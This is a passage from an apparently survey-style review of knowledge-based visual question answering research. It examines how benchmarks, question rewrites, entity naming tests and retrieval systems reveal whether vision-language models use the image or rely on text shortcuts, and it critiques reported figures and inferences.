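Each new question is meant to need one more fact than the one before, but the last question is easier to guess. Many birds live where there are trees, so a model could answer correctly without recognising the woodpecker or even having the picture. Keeping the visual triples in the chain doesn't guarantee that a model needs them. The researchers did not test the questions without images, which would have shown how many had this problem.

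They extended about 2,600 questions from OK-VQA and 600 from A-OKVQA, then tested five VLMs. Accuracy on OK-VQA, in percent, was:

| Model | Original | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 47.6 | 42.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.9 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude | 52.3 | 46.0 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.5 | 36.5 | 31.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.4 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 33.0 |

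On A-OKVQA it was:

| Model | Original | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.1 | 50.8 | 41.3 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.0 | 46.6 | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| Claude | 57.7 | 48.9 | 38.7 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60.8 | 38.6 | 30.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4 | 44.0 | 37.4 | 30.9 |

A model without shortcuts should also lose accuracy as the chain grows. If it identifies the bird in half of the pictures and gets each additional fact right 90% of the time, its accuracy should fall from 50% to 45% after one hop and about 41% after two. GPT-4o's results on OK-VQA are close to this. A steady decline therefore mainly shows that longer chains are harder.

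LLaVA-OneVision's results are more suspicious. It had the highest accuracy on both sets of original questions and the lowest after every extension. Adding the first hop lowered its accuracy on OK-VQA by 17 points, compared with 5 for Qwen2.5-VL, which is the same size. The researchers suggest that a large first drop may mean the benchmark was in a model's training data. LLaVA-OneVision could also have learned what kind of answer is usually correct on OK-VQA without memorising particular questions, or it may have learned fewer of the added facts.

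The facts seem mostly sound. People who checked 150 extended questions judged 95.0% of them reasonable and 96.8% of the triples correct. However, GPT-4o extracted the triples, judged whether answers matched the key and was one of the models tested. It ranked third on the original OK-VQA questions but first after every extension. The added facts are ones GPT-4o could already produce, so the method may favour it. Facts from a knowledge base wouldn't depend on any of the tested models.

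### New questions about the same image

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had a language model write new questions about them. They grouped the images into six categories, including charts, text in images and spatial reasoning. OK-VQA is one of the benchmarks, but most of the material is general VQA.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image, each in a different way:

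- Question-Guided: it rewrote the original question into a harder one that depends more on the image.
- Subquestion-Guided: it merged several simple questions about the picture into one.
- Multi-Signal: it merged simple questions from a step-by-step chat with the original question and a summary of the chat.
- Vision-Grounded: it wrote a question from the image alone.

Another language model, Qwen3-14B, judged the answers of eleven VLMs. The accuracies that the researchers report, in percent, are:

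| Model | Original | Multi-Signal | Subquestion-Guided | Question-Guided | Vision-Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 54.3 | 47.8 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 58.5 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9 | 43.7 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 45.7 | 42.0 |
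| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 20.6 | 15.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 47.2 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 18.7 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 45.7 | 34.6 | 29.8 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 15.2 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 29.1 | 22.6 | 19.1 | 10.0 |

The researchers also ran six models with open weights without the images:

| Model, no image | Original | Multi-Signal | Subquestion-Guided | Question-Guided | Vision-Grounded |
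|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.7 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.0 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 5.6 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 5.4 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The scores on the Vision-Grounded questions don't match the wide gap that Singla and colleagues describe between open models (10–16%) and proprietary ones (27–38%). Qwen3.5-397B, which has open weights, scored the 38.4% at the top of the proprietary range, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the highest score overall.

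Some of the accuracy figures with images also conflict with each other. The paper breaks accuracy down by category, and the average across categories, weighted by the number of images, should match the overall accuracy. It does for the last five models in the first table. For the other six, the breakdown gives Vision-Grounded accuracies 6 or 16 points higher than the overall figures. For four of those six, the Multi-Signal breakdown averages to the accuracy listed for the original questions, so the researchers may have mixed up some columns. Whichever figures are right, every model does worse on the Vision-Grounded questions than on the originals, but the size of the drop is reliable only for the last five models.

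### Harder questions or less helpful text?

Keeping the image the same rules out a change of image as the cause of differences in accuracy, but the questions differ in more than phrasing. The fixed image therefore doesn't establish Singla and colleagues' claim that these differences must reflect how far each phrasing lets a model answer from memorised text.

The variants ask about different things from the original questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their similarity to the originals from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 1.31 for Vision-Grounded to 3.16 for Multi-Signal. The variants are also harder. Gemini's instructions called for "extremely challenging" questions that need complex reasoning. Claude rated the difficulty of the originals at 2.50 out of 5 and the new sets at 3.64 to 4.07, with Vision-Grounded the hardest.

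Suppose the original question is "What is next to the bowl?" and the new one is "How many utensils have handles pointing away from the bowl?" A model may use the image both times and fail only the second, harder question. Its lower score would not show whether it had guessed the first answer.

The results without images support this explanation. Without the image, models scored only 5–9% on the original questions, which suggests that they had not been answering them from the text alone. The five models with dependable figures scored 25 to 40 points lower on the Vision-Grounded questions than on the original ones when given the image, but only 2 to 5 points lower without it. By this rough estimate, the loss of helpful text explains at most about a seventh of the drop with the image for any of these models.

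The count could be too low because a model may decline to answer when the image is missing, even though it would guess if it had an image. The test also misses shortcuts that combine question words with something visible in the image. This leaves the main claim without direct support.

Difficulty doesn't explain all of the differences in scores either. Claude gave the Question-Guided and Multi-Signal questions almost the same difficulty rating (3.76 and 3.77), yet the five models scored 10 to 18 points higher on Multi-Signal. Without the image, they still scored 3 to 5 points higher on Multi-Signal, so more helpful text could account for roughly a quarter to a third of the 10-to-18-point difference. The ratings are crude, though, and questions with the same average rating may not have been equally hard for these models.

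Singla and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy could fall because the new questions are harder for reasons unrelated to vision. Their main reply is the test without images, which is good evidence that the questions require the picture. But the same result holds for the original questions, so it gives no reason to think that text had inflated the models' scores on them.

They also tried to show that the new questions have usable answers. In one experiment, they gave the models the original question or the simpler sub-questions, with their answers, before asking the new question. Accuracy rose most when this help matched how the new question was made, with average gains of 8.0 points on Question-Guided, 18.0 on Subquestion-Guided and 18.5 on Multi-Signal. Some of these averages depend on the conflicting figures. For the five models with dependable figures, the gains were about 5, 14 and 14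 points.

The researchers conclude that the models had failed to gather the visual evidence they needed. But the hints may have supplied that evidence as text. If a model is told that the table holds two spoons and one fork, it can work out the number of utensils without using the image. Hints also help with hard questions, so the gains don't show whether the models had struggled because the questions were difficult or because they relied on text. The experiment leaves out the Vision-Grounded questions, where accuracy fell furthest, because they have no source question to use as a hint.

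Two or three people checked each of the 2,160 generated answers and agreed 98.3% of the time. They corrected 11.7% of the answers for Subquestion-Guided, 11.9% for Multi-Signal, 21.9% for Question-Guided and 42.8% for Vision-Grounded. The corrections make the answer key more reliable, but they also suggest that the Vision-Grounded questions are difficult, since Gemini often answered them incorrectly even though it had the image and wrote the questions itself.

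### Training on the new questions

Singla and colleagues next asked whether training could make a model rely less on text. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. A correct answer earned 0.7 points and the required format earned another 0.3. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on each type of question, using 440 images, and tested it on the other 100. Training did not change the part of the model that processes images.

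| Type of question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Question-Guided | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Subquestion-Guided | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| Multi-Signal | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| Vision-Grounded | 21.5% | 39.3% |

The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format. For a stronger test, they used 200 questions, 160 from six benchmarks outside their original sources and 40 from ViLP, a benchmark designed to expose reliance on text. The untrained model scored 40.9%. The version trained on Question-Guided questions scored 58.4%, and the other three trained versions scored between 48.6% and 52.6%.

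The gains on unfamiliar questions are too broad to come from memorising the training images, but they don't show that the model relied less on text. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so a model could get a higher reward without making more use of the picture, by reasoning more carefully or by reliably finishing its answers. Both improvements would carry over to other benchmarks. Running the trained versions without images would help settle this, as would changing the image and checking whether their answers change.

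### Searching for questions that a model fails

The rewrites so far follow a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the tested model's mistakes. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a question writer to look for questions the model gets wrong. It adapts fuzz testing, in which software engineers feed a program many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. It covers general VQA, using everyday photographs from the COCO dataset.

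For each photograph and skill, such as counting or recognising colours, Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes several questions in different styles. Some rephrase a simple question, while others add a negation, a misleading suggestion or an imaginary change to the scene. The target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answers them. GPT-4o judges the answers, and people decide the uncertain cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is then trained to write more questions like those the target got wrong. After four rounds, the target's accuracy on newly written questions had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%.

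The search found several recurring weaknesses. Models tended to answer "yes" too often, and they struggled to count more than about five objects. Some changed their answer when a question asked what was closer to "the camera" instead of "you". They also often failed when asked how many cars there would be if 20 more arrived. Most of these are problems with counting, wording or reasoning, and a model that uses the image can still have them.

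The fall to 65.53% is not an estimate of how often the target model fails in general. A failure rate depends on which questions count. If $p(q)$ is the share of question $q$ among the questions of interest, and $e(q)$ is 1 when the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, then the failure rate is

$$R = \sum_q p(q)\,e(q).$$

Training the question writer changes $p(q)$ by making questions with $e(q) = 1$ more common, so the measured failure rate rises even though the target model stays the same. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 questions about kitchen utensils. A perfect search would return only those 10, so the measured failure rate would be 100% when the true rate is 1%.

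GPT-4o's failure rate depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. It failed 1.0% of the questions written by Llama 3.2 and 7.6% of those it wrote itself. For the trained writer's questions, Xu and colleagues report a failure rate of 34.47% in one comparison but an accuracy of 83.86%, or a failure rate of about 16%, in another. The higher failure rate is identical to the target model's, so it may be a copying error. Even the lower one is more than double the rate on GPT-4o's own questions.

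A search can still find a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to test for. To measure how common it is, a researcher would then need a new sample of questions, chosen without regard to whether the model fails them.

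## Naming the entity instead of showing it

A question can refer to its subject by name or only through a picture. "In what year was Stonehenge legally protected?" uses a textual reference. Replacing "Stonehenge" with "the landmark in the image" and adding a photograph of it makes the reference visual, but the answer is still 1882. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) put both versions to LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, an open vision-language model (VLM), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* The model answered 1882 when the question named Stonehenge and 1970 when Stonehenge appeared only in the photograph.

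Naming the entity (the particular person, place or thing) means the model only has to recall the fact, without recognising the entity first. Comparing this answer with the one it gives from the image helps show which step went wrong.

### What the two answers can show

| Entity named | Entity shown | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model recalled the fact and probably recognised the entity |
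| Right | Wrong | The model can recall the fact, but it didn't recognise the entity or didn't connect the two |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model probably lacks the fact, and may or may not have recognised the entity |
| Wrong | Right | Something in the picture gave the answer away, or the model guessed |

When the model answers correctly only if the question names the entity, a researcher can also ask it what the picture shows. If it names another stone circle instead of Stonehenge, recognition failed. If it answers "Stonehenge", it can recognise the place and recall the date, but it didn't connect the two when the question relied on the picture. Ashok and colleagues call this a linking failure.

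Two right answers don't prove that the model recognised the person. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a picture of someone in the French national team's uniform. The uniform alone suggested that the person speaks French. If the model knows nothing about this person by name, the same cue produces the odd result in the last row.

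A right answer to the named question doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, either. "In which city is the Gateway of India located?" names the country, so a model could guess Mumbai. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses a similar series of tests. The model must recognise the entity, then answer the original question. If it fails, it answers again with the name added and the image still present. The paper cautions that the resulting labels describe behaviour and don't prove whether a fact is in the model's weights.

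### Building the pairs automatically

Ashok and colleagues wanted pairs in which only a linking failure could plausibly explain a wrong answer. They generated them in four steps:

1. They took pictures from three image-classification datasets: CIFAR100 (everyday objects and animals), Food101 (dishes) and Landmarks. The label of each picture served as the entity's name.
2. A program fetched the Wikipedia article about the entity and kept short passages that named it. Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only language model, wrote questions and answers from these passages and added others from its own knowledge.
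3. The program dropped a question if it didn't name the entity, if the answer did, or if the answer was longer than seven words. It also dropped questions that Llama judged to have several answers or answered incorrectly.
4. For each remaining question, they made a second version that replaced the name with a phrase such as "the landmark in the image".

They added arithmetic questions based on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. "5 + 17 =" became "the digit in the image + 17 =".

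Every VLM then had to pass three filters on each item before the researchers measured anything. Ashok and colleagues combined the images and questions as follows:

| Purpose | Image | Question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check recognition | The entity | What is in the image? | The model names the entity |
| Check knowledge | The entity | Names the entity | The model answers correctly |
| Remove guessable items | Uninformative | Doesn't name the entity | The model answers wrongly |
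| Measure textual reference | Uninformative | Names the entity | None |
| Measure visual reference | The entity | Doesn't name the entity | None |

The model answered each question under four uninformative conditions: a black image, a white image, random noise and no real image. Its most common answer across the four determined whether an item was guessable. This blind test of individual questions removes those a model can answer from their wording alone. An average of 792 items remained for each combination of model and dataset, excluding three combinations with fewer than 100.

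### Accuracy falls by half

The seven models were three versions of LLaVA, two versions of InstructBLIP, GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini. The researchers told the models to state the answer directly, and counted a response as correct if it contained the expected answer or was contained in it.

The models averaged 84.70% accuracy with textual reference and 42.05% with visual reference. Under exact matching, the averages were 52.87% and 23.85%. Ashok and colleagues report that every model lost over half its accuracy. They put the average fall at 58.95%, although the relative fall between the first two averages is 50.4%. They seem to have measured from the 100% that every item scored in the knowledge filter, which would make the fall 57.95%.

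Poor recognition is an unlikely cause because the model had already named the entity in the same photograph. Missing knowledge is also unlikely because the model had answered the same question correctly when the question included the name. The researchers turned off random sampling, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference. The clearest evidence comes from items where a model had read the digit and done the sum correctly. On these, accuracy was 98.66% with the digit written in the question and 31.28% with the digit in the picture.

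The model answered every retained item correctly when given both the entity's name and its picture. When an uninformative picture replaced the entity's and the question stayed the same, accuracy fell from 100% to 84.70%. The filters therefore let through some fragile answers, and similar fragility might account for about 15 of the 58 points lost under visual reference.

Some questions also make little sense once the name is gone. One asks which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska (the Dalton Highway). Its entity is "road", and a photograph of an ordinary road doesn't help anyone answer the question. Three of the researchers checked 99 questions and found most of them relevant and correctly answered, but they judged nothing else.

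Filtering out guessable items removes questions that a model would often have answered correctly under visual reference, which makes the drop in accuracy larger than it would be on an unfiltered dataset. The 50% figure applies to items where the model recognizes the entity and knows the fact but can't guess the answer, and is not an estimate of how often VLMs fail at KB-VQA.

### Signs of a failed link inside the model

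Ashok and colleagues next looked for traces of linking failures in LLaVA-Vicuna-7B. A VLM passes its input through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the internal state at each layer into a rough prediction of the next word. Ashok and colleagues made the questions multiple choice so that the model's first output would be the letter of its answer.

When the model answered correctly, the probability of its eventual answer began to rise at an earlier layer. Answers that took shape mostly after layers 15–25, where earlier research suggests models recall facts, were often wrong. The model's internal states in successful cases were also more similar to those it produced when given both the picture and the name. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction* suggests that the model may fail because information about the entity takes so many layers to travel from the image to the end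 of the question that too few are left to look up the fact. Both results fit this explanation, but they are correlations and don't prove it.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the state at the 20th layer and predicts whether the answer will be wrong. They compared it with always predicting the more common outcome and with a threshold on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own answer. The accuracies were:

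| Dataset | Probe | Perplexity | More common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.34% | 54.97% | 81.46% |
| CIFAR100 | 98.07% | 64.98% | 64.01% |
| Food101 | 94.61% | 67.66% | 66.47% |
| Landmarks | 92.55% | 68.32% | 52.80% |
| OK-VQA | 64.32% | 60.16% | 51.34% |

The probe is much weaker on OK-VQA, whose questions haven't gone through the filters. Wrong answers there can come from poor recognition, a missing fact or a disputed answer key, and the probe may detect those causes less reliably.

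A system can use such a probe to decide when to abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the perplexity threshold, coverage on OK-VQA was 57.97% and risk was 42.08%. With a probe trained on the three other picture datasets, coverage rose to 66.58%, but risk fell only to 39.23%.

The paper's headline result comes from averaging the two methods' predictions. The abstract reports an absolute gain of 7.87% in coverage and an absolute reduction of 0.9% in risk compared with perplexity alone, but these are relative changes. In percentage points, coverage rose by about 3.8 and risk fell by about 0.3 on average over four datasets.

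### Recognition failures on ViQuAE

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* reaches a different diagnosis. It tested four thinking VLMs, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on all 1,257 ViQuAE test questions, including questions about entities that a model couldn't recognise. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B.

Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and judged what the tested model had identified in the picture. On average, 76.3% of the errors were recognition failures, in which the model mistook the entity for another. The researchers then asked those questions again with the entity's name in place of the image, and the models answered 84.9% correctly on average. Naming the entity would therefore fix roughly 65% of all errors (76.3% × 84.9%).

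This control may overstate what the models know. Putting a name back into a ViQuAE question nearly restores the public trivia question it came from, and a model that saw that question and its answer in training could repeat the answer. The paper reports the result of naming the entity for recognition failures but not for the remaining 23.7% of errors, so it is unclear how many of those were linking failures and how many came from missing facts.

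#### Giving the model a clue

The researchers next tested what helps a thinking model recognise an entity by comparing general descriptions with "entity-recall clues", distinctive details that bring a particular entity to mind. For example, in a painting of two bearded men in robes, two keys beside one man suggest that he is Saint Peter, because keys are his traditional attribute.

The experiment used different questions from the 1,257 in the test. It took 1,610 pictures from ViQuAE's training and validation sets and 2,446 from the PopVQA dataset, and asked the model only to name what each picture showed. GPT-6.1 Sol proposed clues, and GPT-6 Luna kept only those that were visible in the picture and let it name the entity without seeing the picture. A separate check removed clues that revealed the answer.

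The researchers chose questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, which means it was able to recognise the entity but didn't do so reliably. They took a failed attempt, found where the reasoning first proposed a wrong entity, and inserted a clue or a general description just before or just after that point. The model then continued from there eight times. The changes in accuracy, compared with inserting nothing, were:

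| Inserted text | Before the wrong candidate | After the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-recall clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

Adding more text about the picture therefore isn't enough, but the right detail can help a model correct a failed attempt. However, the model has less to recognise from the picture when it is given the clue, because GPT-6 Luna had already identified the entity from those words alone. The experiment also left out entities that a model never recognises, so the result is little evidence about them.

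A training experiment gave more direct evidence that recognition limits accuracy. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward two smaller Qwen models for naming entities correctly and for mentioning useful clues as they reasoned. The training included no knowledge questions, yet average accuracy on three KB-VQA benchmarks rose by 2.0 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 1.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Rewarding only correct names raised accuracy by 1.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. Better recognition seems to have let the models use facts they already had, though the gains are small.

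### How both findings can be true

The two papers start from different sets of questions. Suppose an invented model sees 100 photographs and can't guess any answers:

| What happens | Photographs |
|---|---|
| It doesn't recognise the entity | 60 |
| It recognises the entity but lacks the fact | 10 |
| It recognises the entity and can recall the fact, but doesn't link them | 15 |
| It answers correctly | 15 |

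The model makes 85 errors, and 60 of them (71%) are recognition failures, so a researcher who keeps every question will conclude that recognition is the bottleneck. A researcher who filters the questions as Ashok and colleagues do will keep only the last two rows. Accuracy on those 30 photographs is 100% when the question names the entity and 50% when it doesn't, so this researcher will conclude that the same model's problem is linking.

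The models also worked differently. Those in the filtered study had to answer directly, while a thinking model can write "this is Stonehenge" and then treat the question as if it had named Stonehenge. Ashok and colleagues accept this possibility but object that it takes extra computation and that a model may fail to mention the right object in a crowded picture. Thinking may well remove many linking failures, but these two studies can't settle whether it does. Applying the filters to a thinking model, with its reasoning turned on and then off, would test this.

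### Testing each stage separately

Recognition isn't always the main obstacle, even when a researcher keeps all the questions. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) annotates 1,149 questions about photographs like those taken with smart glasses. The scenes are often crowded, and the object a question asks about can be small or off-centre. The annotations let researchers test separately whether a model can locate the object, name it and answer the question once it has the name.

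In the location test, each model had to draw a box around the object. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The best Qwen2.5-VL model succeeded on 67.8% of questions, and GPT-5 did much worse. But when the models had to name the object instead, GPT-5 was right about 60% of the time and the proprietary models did best. GPT-5 was evidently finding many objects that it couldn't mark with coordinates. A model can therefore fail a stage test because of the required answer format, even when it has the ability being tested.

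The question's wording also helped the models recognise the object. Replacing the question with a generic one, such as "What is this object?", lowered their accuracy at naming the object by 7.9 points. For example, a question that mentions an SUV rules out most other objects that might be in the scene.

The researchers then put the correct name into each question and removed the image:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-5 |
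|---|---|---|
| Original question with image | 26.2% | 48.9% |
| Entity named, no image | 34.7% | 59.6% |
| Entity named, with retrieved text | 57.2% | 73.3% |

Naming the entity reduced GPT-5's errors by only 20.9%, compared with roughly 65% for the thinking models on ViQuAE. The 20.9% is net of any questions that GPT-5 got wrong only after losing the image. Oh and colleagues still conclude that finding and reasoning about facts is the main bottleneck. The large gains from retrieved text, particularly for Qwen, support this conclusion. Cropping the photograph to the object before the image search added only 0.7 points for GPT-5 and 0.3 for Qwen when image and text retrieval were both running.

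The contrast with ViQuAE probably comes largely from the questions. ViQuAE's questions come from trivia, whereas one of the questions here asks whether the Lexus GX 470 is sold in South America. A model may not know that even when given the car's name. The step that limits accuracy therefore depends on both the dataset and the model.

GPT-5 couldn't name about 40% of the objects, yet supplying the names raised its accuracy by only 10.7 points. It may have lacked facts about the obscure objects it failed to recognise. It may also have answered some questions correctly without identifying the object, which is easy if the answer is yes or no.

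### Right answers without recognition

Figures in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* show that this does happen. Before any extra training, the smaller Qwen models did better at giving a fact about the entity in each ViQuAE test picture than at naming it:

| Model | Name of the entity | Fact about the entity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.6% | 55.9% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference means that on at least 14 of every 100 pictures, the model gave the right fact but not the right name when asked for it. This could be a shortcut, since some ViQuAE questions can be answered without the picture, as Chen and colleagues found with text-only PaLM. But the factual question may also help the model recognise the entity, as the word "SUV" does. A rough identification is sometimes enough too, so a model that can tell a building is a French cathedral, but not which one, can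 still name the country.

In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) treat a similar gap as evidence of the knowledge-recall shortcut. They collected diagrams from Wikipedia, such as charts, maps and scientific drawings, and had Gemini write four multiple-choice questions about each. One tests whether the model can recognise a part of the diagram, such as which colour stands for the channel ITV4 in a graph of television viewing. The others test relations between parts, related background knowledge, and reasoning.

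They tested 15 open VLMs on 1,500 diagrams. The models saw the original diagram, a plain graph drawn from triples that describe its content, or the same triples written as sentences. Average accuracy was:

| Input | Recognition | Relations | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Graph of triples | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| Sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

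Chi and colleagues reason that recognition is the simplest task and the basis for the others, so if models do worse at it than at the other tasks, they must be answering some of the other questions from stored knowledge. The researchers conclude that the shortcut has a moderate effect of about 5 points.

The inference assumes that the recognition questions are no harder than the rest, but there are signs that they are. Recognition also has the lowest score when the models read sentences, which require no visual recognition. It scores 2.0 points below the average of the other three tasks when the models read sentences, and 5.8 points below when they see diagrams. So part of the gap with diagrams, perhaps a third, is unrelated to seeing the diagram.

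The way the researchers filtered the diagrams probably widened the gap. According to the paper's appendix, they discarded a diagram if Gemini could answer its recognition question without the image. They didn't apply this rule to the other three questions, so more of those may be guessable without the diagram. A model could score higher on them by using either stored knowledge or patterns in the answer options. Running all four tasks without the diagram would help separate these explanations, but Chi and colleagues did this only for recognition, where they expected stored knowledge to matter least.

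The gap also varies widely between models. BLIP-3 scored 42.9% on recognition and 72.7–75.0% on the other tasks, and leaving it out reduces the average gap from 5.8 points to about 4.0. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the gap was 0.9 points with diagrams and 1.4 with sentences, so seeing the diagram instead of reading its content did not widen the gap. The paper contradicts itself about model size, first concluding that larger Qwen models are less prone to the shortcut and later that the shortcut tends to be more pronounced in larger models.

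Chi and colleagues also describe a case in which LLaMA-3.2-90B called a scatter plot a line graph but described its trends correctly. They think the model bypassed the picture and relied on memorised knowledge. But someone can see that a cloud of points slopes upwards without knowing what the chart type is called. The mistake would be better evidence if the later answer depended on the step the model got wrong, as when a model misreads which colour stands for ITV4 and still gives the channel's correct share of viewers.

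A wrong answer to a question that relies on the image is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a shortcut. The model may have attempted both steps and failed at one, either by mistaking Stonehenge for another stone circle and giving that circle's date, or by recognising Stonehenge but failing to retrieve its date. Better evidence would be the particular wrong answer that the shortcut would produce, such as "spoon" for a ladle, from a model that can name the ladle when asked.

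## When the image alone leads to the right document

A system that searches a database can answer a question about a photograph of Stonehenge without naming the monument. It can match the photograph to another one of Stonehenge, open the article paired with that second photograph, and read the answer there. This works well on most KB-VQA benchmarks because the article about the pictured entity nearly always contains the answer. It also lets a system find the right document without using the question, which is a visual shortcut.

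### From picture to passage

EchoSight, one of the systems from the audit of InfoSeek and E-VQA, answers a question in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns the photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures.
2. A search program compares this vector with those of the pictures in a collection of Wikipedia articles, and keeps the articles with the closest pictures.
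3. A second model, the re-ranker, scores the sections of those articles against the image and the question, and picks one.
4. A language model reads the question and the chosen section and writes the answer.

The question is not used until the third step. According to *WikiSeeker* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most earlier systems also search with the image alone. When Ma and colleagues reworded 76% of the questions in their InfoSeek test set, the first search returned exactly the same articles.

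Researchers score the search by recall@k, the share of questions for which the right article is among the first k results. On the repaired questions, the first search had a recall@1 of 43.5% on InfoSeek, with 100,000 articles to choose from, and 13.4% on E-VQA, with 2 million. Recall@20 was 75.8% on InfoSeek and 48.9% on E-VQA.

Leaving the question out of the first search does little harm on these benchmarks, because each photograph usually has one prominent subject and the system needs the question only to choose a passage. As a result, a system that always looks up the most prominent thing scores as well as one that works out what the question refers to.

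Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, measured how much the question contributes to retrieval. They trained a version of MuKA, a retriever that normally searches with both the image and the question, without the question. On E-VQA, this version achieved nearly 90% of the recall@5 and recall@10 of the standard one.

The real figure may be lower, because the image-only version may still have included some information from the question. MuKA represents the question with separate vectors, but it also mixes the question's words into the image vectors. Lee and colleagues describe removing the separate question vectors and leaving everything else the same, so the mixing may have remained.

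### Questions about a different article

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called RETINA in which the article about the pictured entity is the wrong one. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the questions:

1. The model reads a Wikipedia article, such as the one about the Pennine Cycleway, a cycling route in northern England. It lists related entities and writes a sentence about how each is connected to the route. One is Scammonden Reservoir, because the route crosses its dam.
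2. The program makes the cycleway the answer and picks a listed entity at random for the picture, in this case the reservoir. It picks another, Cumbria, to narrow down the answer.
3. The model writes a question that refers to the pictured entity only as "this reservoir". It might ask which cycling path crosses this reservoir's dam and runs through Cumbria. The program adds a photograph of the reservoir.
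4. The model rewords the question. The program discards it if a keyword search using only the question still finds the cycleway's article in the first five results.

The program also avoids using photographs of entities whose own articles mention the answer. A system that matches the photograph to the reservoir's article will therefore not find the cycleway there.

This produced 120,000 training questions. For the test set, three people checked 6,800 generated questions and judged 98.4% of them factually valid, but only 29.16% had a single right answer and needed both the image and the text. Of the rejected questions, 75% had several right answers and 21% could be answered without the image. Lee and colleagues kept 2,000 good questions, half of them about articles that also appear in the training set ("seen") and half about new ones ("unseen"). The training questions didn't go through this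 selection, so if the same rates hold, about 15% of them can be answered without the image.

They trained four existing retrievers, and one of their own called MIMIR, on E-VQA and RETINA together. Recall@5 was:

| Retriever | Stored with each article | E-VQA | RETINA, seen | RETINA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreFLMR | Text | 63.9% | 23.6% | 11.1% |
| UniIR | Text and one picture | 22.0% | 13.8% | 4.7% |
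| ReT | Text and one picture | 46.3% | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| MuKA | Text and one picture | 64.9% | 20.8% | 8.6% |
| MIMIR | Text and several pictures | 65.8% | 43.2% | 36.9% |

The loss of picture-to-picture matching can't explain all of these drops. PreFLMR stores no pictures with its articles, yet its recall on seen articles was 40 points lower on RETINA than on E-VQA, close to MuKA's 44-point drop. RETINA's wording is also harder, because the program removed questions that a keyword search could solve. PreFLMR might still use a version of the shortcut by matching the photograph to text about the pictured entity.

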